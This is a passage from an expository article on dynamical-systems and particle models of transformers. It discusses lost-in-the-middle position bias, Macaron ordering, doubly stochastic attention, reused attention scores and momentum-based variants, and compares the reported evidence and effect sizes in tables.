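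The derivation of log n doesn't need the particle picture, because it concerns one layer and no tokens move. It works just as well for a head that gives one relevant token score 1 and n irrelevant tokens score ρ. The particle picture adds a reason to worry about spread-out attention, namely that repeated averaging makes tokens merge.

### Why models neglect the middle of a long input

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when that document came first, 54% when it was tenth and 63% when it was last. In *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon* (2026), Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi derive a curve of this shape from a particle model.

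In this model, tokens lie on a circle, and each one is attracted only by earlier tokens. The model uses the unnormalised kernel and multiplies the pull of token k on token j by exp(−λ(j − k)/N), where N is the number of tokens. This factor favours recent tokens and corresponds to ALiBi, an existing position encoding. The circle has M equally spaced code points, one for each word in a small vocabulary. To "retrieve" a word from some position in the prompt, the last token must end up closer to that word's code point than to any other.

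If the starting tokens are random and independent, the mean-field limit predicts the same accuracy for every position. In that limit a single token has no measurable effect on the last one. The dependence on position appears only in correlations of order 1/N, so Duerinckx and colleagues have to calculate beyond the limit. For one frequency component of the signal, they find that a source at relative position s influences the last token in proportion to

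[λe^(−λ(1−s)) / (1 − e^(−λ))] × (c + c²Y/2 + c³Y²/12 + …), with Y = log((e^λ − 1)/(e^(λs) − 1)).

Here c combines the strength of the attraction with depth. The factor in square brackets is the source's direct weight in the last token's update, and it is largest at the end of the prompt. In the series, the term c represents direct influence, the next term represents influence through one intermediate token, and so on. An early token has more later tokens to act through, so Y is large near the beginning. Tokens in the middle therefore benefit least from the direct weight and the indirect routes combined.

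The following values are for λ = 1.

| Position of the source | Influence, c = 0.5 | Influence, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87 | 4.12 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 2.07 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 1.52 |
| 100% | 0.79 | 1.58 |

The values in both columns form a U, but the lowest point moves from about 25% to about 60% of the way through the prompt when c doubles. The theorem guarantees a single minimum only if c is small enough, below about 1.26 for λ = 1. Without the position factor (λ = 0), the advantage at the end disappears.

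The theory predicts the right shape but far too small a change in accuracy. It calculates that change by multiplying the influence profile by √(2π)/(MN). With M = 8 and a prompt of N = 4,000 tokens, raising the influence by 1 raises accuracy by 0.008 percentage points, whereas Nelson Liu and colleagues measured a drop of more than 20 points. In the toy model every token has a small and roughly equal weight, but a trained model can give most of a head's attention to the relevant document.

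Duerinckx and colleagues call their model a caricature. They support it with simulations and its resemblance to the published curve, but they don't fit the curve to a trained model. One simulation still produced a U shape with 48 tokens in more than two dimensions and random matrices close to the identity. Their theory also excludes rotary position encodings, which enter the query-key product and can't be written as a separate weight.

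*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a rival explanation, tracing the U shape to the causal mask and the residual connections at initialisation rather than to motion on a circle. The mask favours early tokens, and the residual path preserves the last one. In Qwen2-0.5B, with inputs of 2,048 tokens, the U shape in the gradients persisted over the first 100 training steps, and the middle became relatively weaker. But 100 steps is a very short time, and attention in the Pythia models was still nearly uniform at that point. A residual connection also carries only a token's own vector, so by itself it should favour the very last token more than the last document.

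*Lost in the Middle at Birth* describes the effect as inevitable in deep models of this type. Huan and Yuan disagree. They show that masking can amplify early positions and that residual paths can preserve an advantage at the end, but that neither forces a U shape by itself. Their conditions for a U shape also depend on the trained weights and the data.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) has the best quantitative evidence. It includes the mask, residual connections and position encodings in rollout, a method that follows attention through successive layers to estimate how much each input token influences the output. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this version reduced the gap between estimated and measured influence by about 85% compared with versions that ignored residual connections or gave them a fixed weight. However, influence on the output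 isn't the same as the accuracy of an answer.

All these explanations came after the phenomenon was observed. In each of them, early tokens benefit because they can act through many later tokens, which requires a causal mask and several layers but not an attractive force. The explanations differ on the advantage at the end. Training similar models with and without a built-in preference for recent tokens would help to distinguish them. If recent documents keep their advantage without that preference, the ALiBi factor can't be the main cause.

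### Architectures from better numerical schemes

If a transformer is a numerical solver, a better numerical scheme might improve it. In 2019, Lu and colleagues tested this idea with Macaron Net, which replaces the usual attention step and full feed-forward step with half a feed-forward step, attention, and another half feed-forward step. This order follows a scheme known as Strang splitting. To keep the number of parameters the same, they made each of the two feed-forward parts half as wide.

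On the WMT14 English-to-German benchmark, the base model's translation score (BLEU, higher is better) rose from 27.3 to 28.9, and the large model's rose from 28.4 to 30.2. On a smaller German-to-English task, the score rose from 34.4 to 35.4. These were substantial gains for the time, and in this case the theory had suggested the design first, unlike in the explanations above.

It is less clear that the numerical argument explains them. Strang splitting has an error of order γ³ per step, compared with γ² for the ordinary sequence, but only if each part is solved accurately enough. A transformer sublayer is a single Euler step, which has an error of order γ² on its own. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the exact answer is 2.718, ten ordinary steps give 2.653 and ten Macaron steps give 2.669. Twenty Macaron steps give 2.693, so halving the step only halves the error, and the scheme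 is still first-order.

The two designs are also more similar in a deep stack than in a single layer. The second half step of one Macaron layer comes immediately before the first half step of the next, so the stack still alternates between attention and feed-forward processing. The main difference is that each feed-forward stage has two nonlinear steps in a row, which could improve a network for reasons unrelated to differential equations.

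*Conformer* (Gulati, Qin and colleagues, 2020) kept the design for speech recognition, placing attention and a convolution between two half-step feed-forward parts. GPT-type language models kept the usual order.

Sander and colleagues instead made the attention weights doubly stochastic, so that every row and every column of the attention matrix sums to one. This improved the accuracy of a small classifier of three-dimensional shapes by one or two percentage points but made almost no difference to a stronger one. The method doesn't depend on the particle picture, and it requires several extra passes over the attention matrix in every layer. It also can't be used in current language models because of their causal mask.

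*Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems* (Dutta, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) used the particle picture to reduce computation. Its model, TransEvolve, calculates the dot products between tokens once and then adjusts the scores with depth instead of recomputing them at every layer. It performed about as well as the original transformer on translation and better on tasks that need only an encoder, such as text classification.

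The saving depends on the interactions changing predictably from layer to layer. An induction head breaks this assumption because its keys contain information that an earlier head has just written. This may be one reason the method did relatively better on classification, and why developers of large language models haven't adopted it.

### Giving tokens momentum

Tokens in ordinary attention have no momentum, but momentum often helps in optimisation. Nesterov's method lets a point keep part of its previous velocity, which for convex functions reduces the error after k steps from order 1/k to order 1/k². *YuriiFormer* (2026) applies this idea to transformers by giving each token a second vector for its velocity. *SympFormer*, by Stein and colleagues, adds a correction because the attention energy comes with its own measure of distance, which changes as the tokens move.

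The first results, from March 2026, looked impressive. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, an ordinary eight-layer model reached a validation loss of 2.469 after 10,000 training steps. YuriiFormer reached 2.404 and the best SympFormer variant 1.839, although that variant took 2.4 times as long to train as the ordinary model. The numerical scheme mattered a great deal, since another variant was no better than the ordinary model, at 2.473, and one was clearly worse, at 2.665.

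In October, Stein and colleagues published a more careful comparison on TinyStories and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. It averages over five or ten training runs and includes a control with momentum but no correction, so the effect of the correction can be separated from that of momentum. It doesn't include the variant that did best in March. The table shows one of the two main corrected versions, and the other did about equally well. "Tied" means that the model repeats two layers four times.

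| Model and data | Ordinary | Momentum only | Momentum and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, TinyStories | 2.659 | 2.578 | 2.572 |
| 4 layers, OpenWebText | 5.395 | 5.258 | 5.255 |
| 8 layers, TinyStories | 1.794 | 1.823 | 1.797 |
| 8 layers, OpenWebText | 4.508 | 4.530 | 4.486 |
| 8 layers tied, TinyStories | 1.995 | 1.996 | 1.957 |
| 8 layers tied, OpenWebText | 4.803 | 4.693 | 4.655 |

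In the four-layer models, nearly all the gain comes from momentum, and the correction's share is much smaller than the variation between runs. In the eight-layer models, adding the correction consistently improves on momentum alone, by 0.03 to 0.04. But without tied weights, the ordinary model is still best on TinyStories. The clearest gain is for tied layers on OpenWebText, where the loss falls by 0.15 and momentum accounts for about three quarters of the drop.

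The corrected models used 1.6 to 2.1 times as much GPU time as the ordinary ones. The four-layer corrected models also had almost twice as many parameters, 6.7 million instead of 3.4 million, mostly because every vocabulary entry needs a starting velocity. All the models trained on the same amount of text, about 100 million tokens. A fairer test for an engineer would give the ordinary model the extra computing time and parameters too.

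The theory doesn't predict a lower loss. Momentum should help the tokens reach the optimum of the attention energy sooner, but training minimises the error in predicting the next word. In the attractive case, the energy's optimum is a single cluster, which a language model has to avoid. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments test a geometrically motivated correction, not the accuracy of a solver. The trained versions replace the exact correction with an approximation and add a causal mask, several heads and normalisation.

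Their October paper does contain one real prediction, for a simpler network. With linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the softmax denominator, and with momentum but no friction, the mean square s of the token coordinates along a suitable direction grows as

s(t) = s₀ / cos²(√(avs₀) t),

where a and v are the strengths of the query-key and value matrices in that direction. If all three constants are 1, s becomes infinite at t = π/2. A network with steps of 0.01 should then reach s = 100 at about layer 147, and the theorem keeps the error in the layer number bounded as the steps shrink. This prediction depends on the continuous description and holds for a fixed number of tokens. But it requires the same weights in every layer and no normalisation, so it doesn't describe existing language models.

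The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Size of effect | Standing in current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising before attention delays merging | Derivation after the fact; check on random weights | Gap shrinks like 1/t² instead of exp(−2t) | Pre-LN was already the default in GPT and LLaMA models |
| β should grow like log n | Theorem for one layer, after the fact | For ρ = 0.5, output cosine of 0.8 at the threshold and 1 below it | Already in use in Qwen and others; different assumptions give different rules |
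| Masking and a recency bias cause neglect of the middle | Theorem and simulations, after the fact | Far below the measured drop of more than 20 points | Not fitted to a trained model; rival accounts include residual connections |
| Macaron ordering improves a transformer | Translation benchmarks for a new design | 1.0 to 1.8 BLEU | Adopted in Conformer for speech; GPT-type models keep the ordinary order |
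| Doubly stochastic attention improves accuracy | Small classification and translation experiments | One or two points for one shape classifier, almost none for another | Unusable with a causal mask |
| Attention scores can be reused over depth | Translation and encoder benchmarks | Similar on translation, better on encoder tasks | Not taken up by large language models |
| Momentum with a geometric correction lowers the loss | Controlled runs on small language models | From no gain to 0.15, for 1.6 to 2.1 times the GPU time | Experimental |
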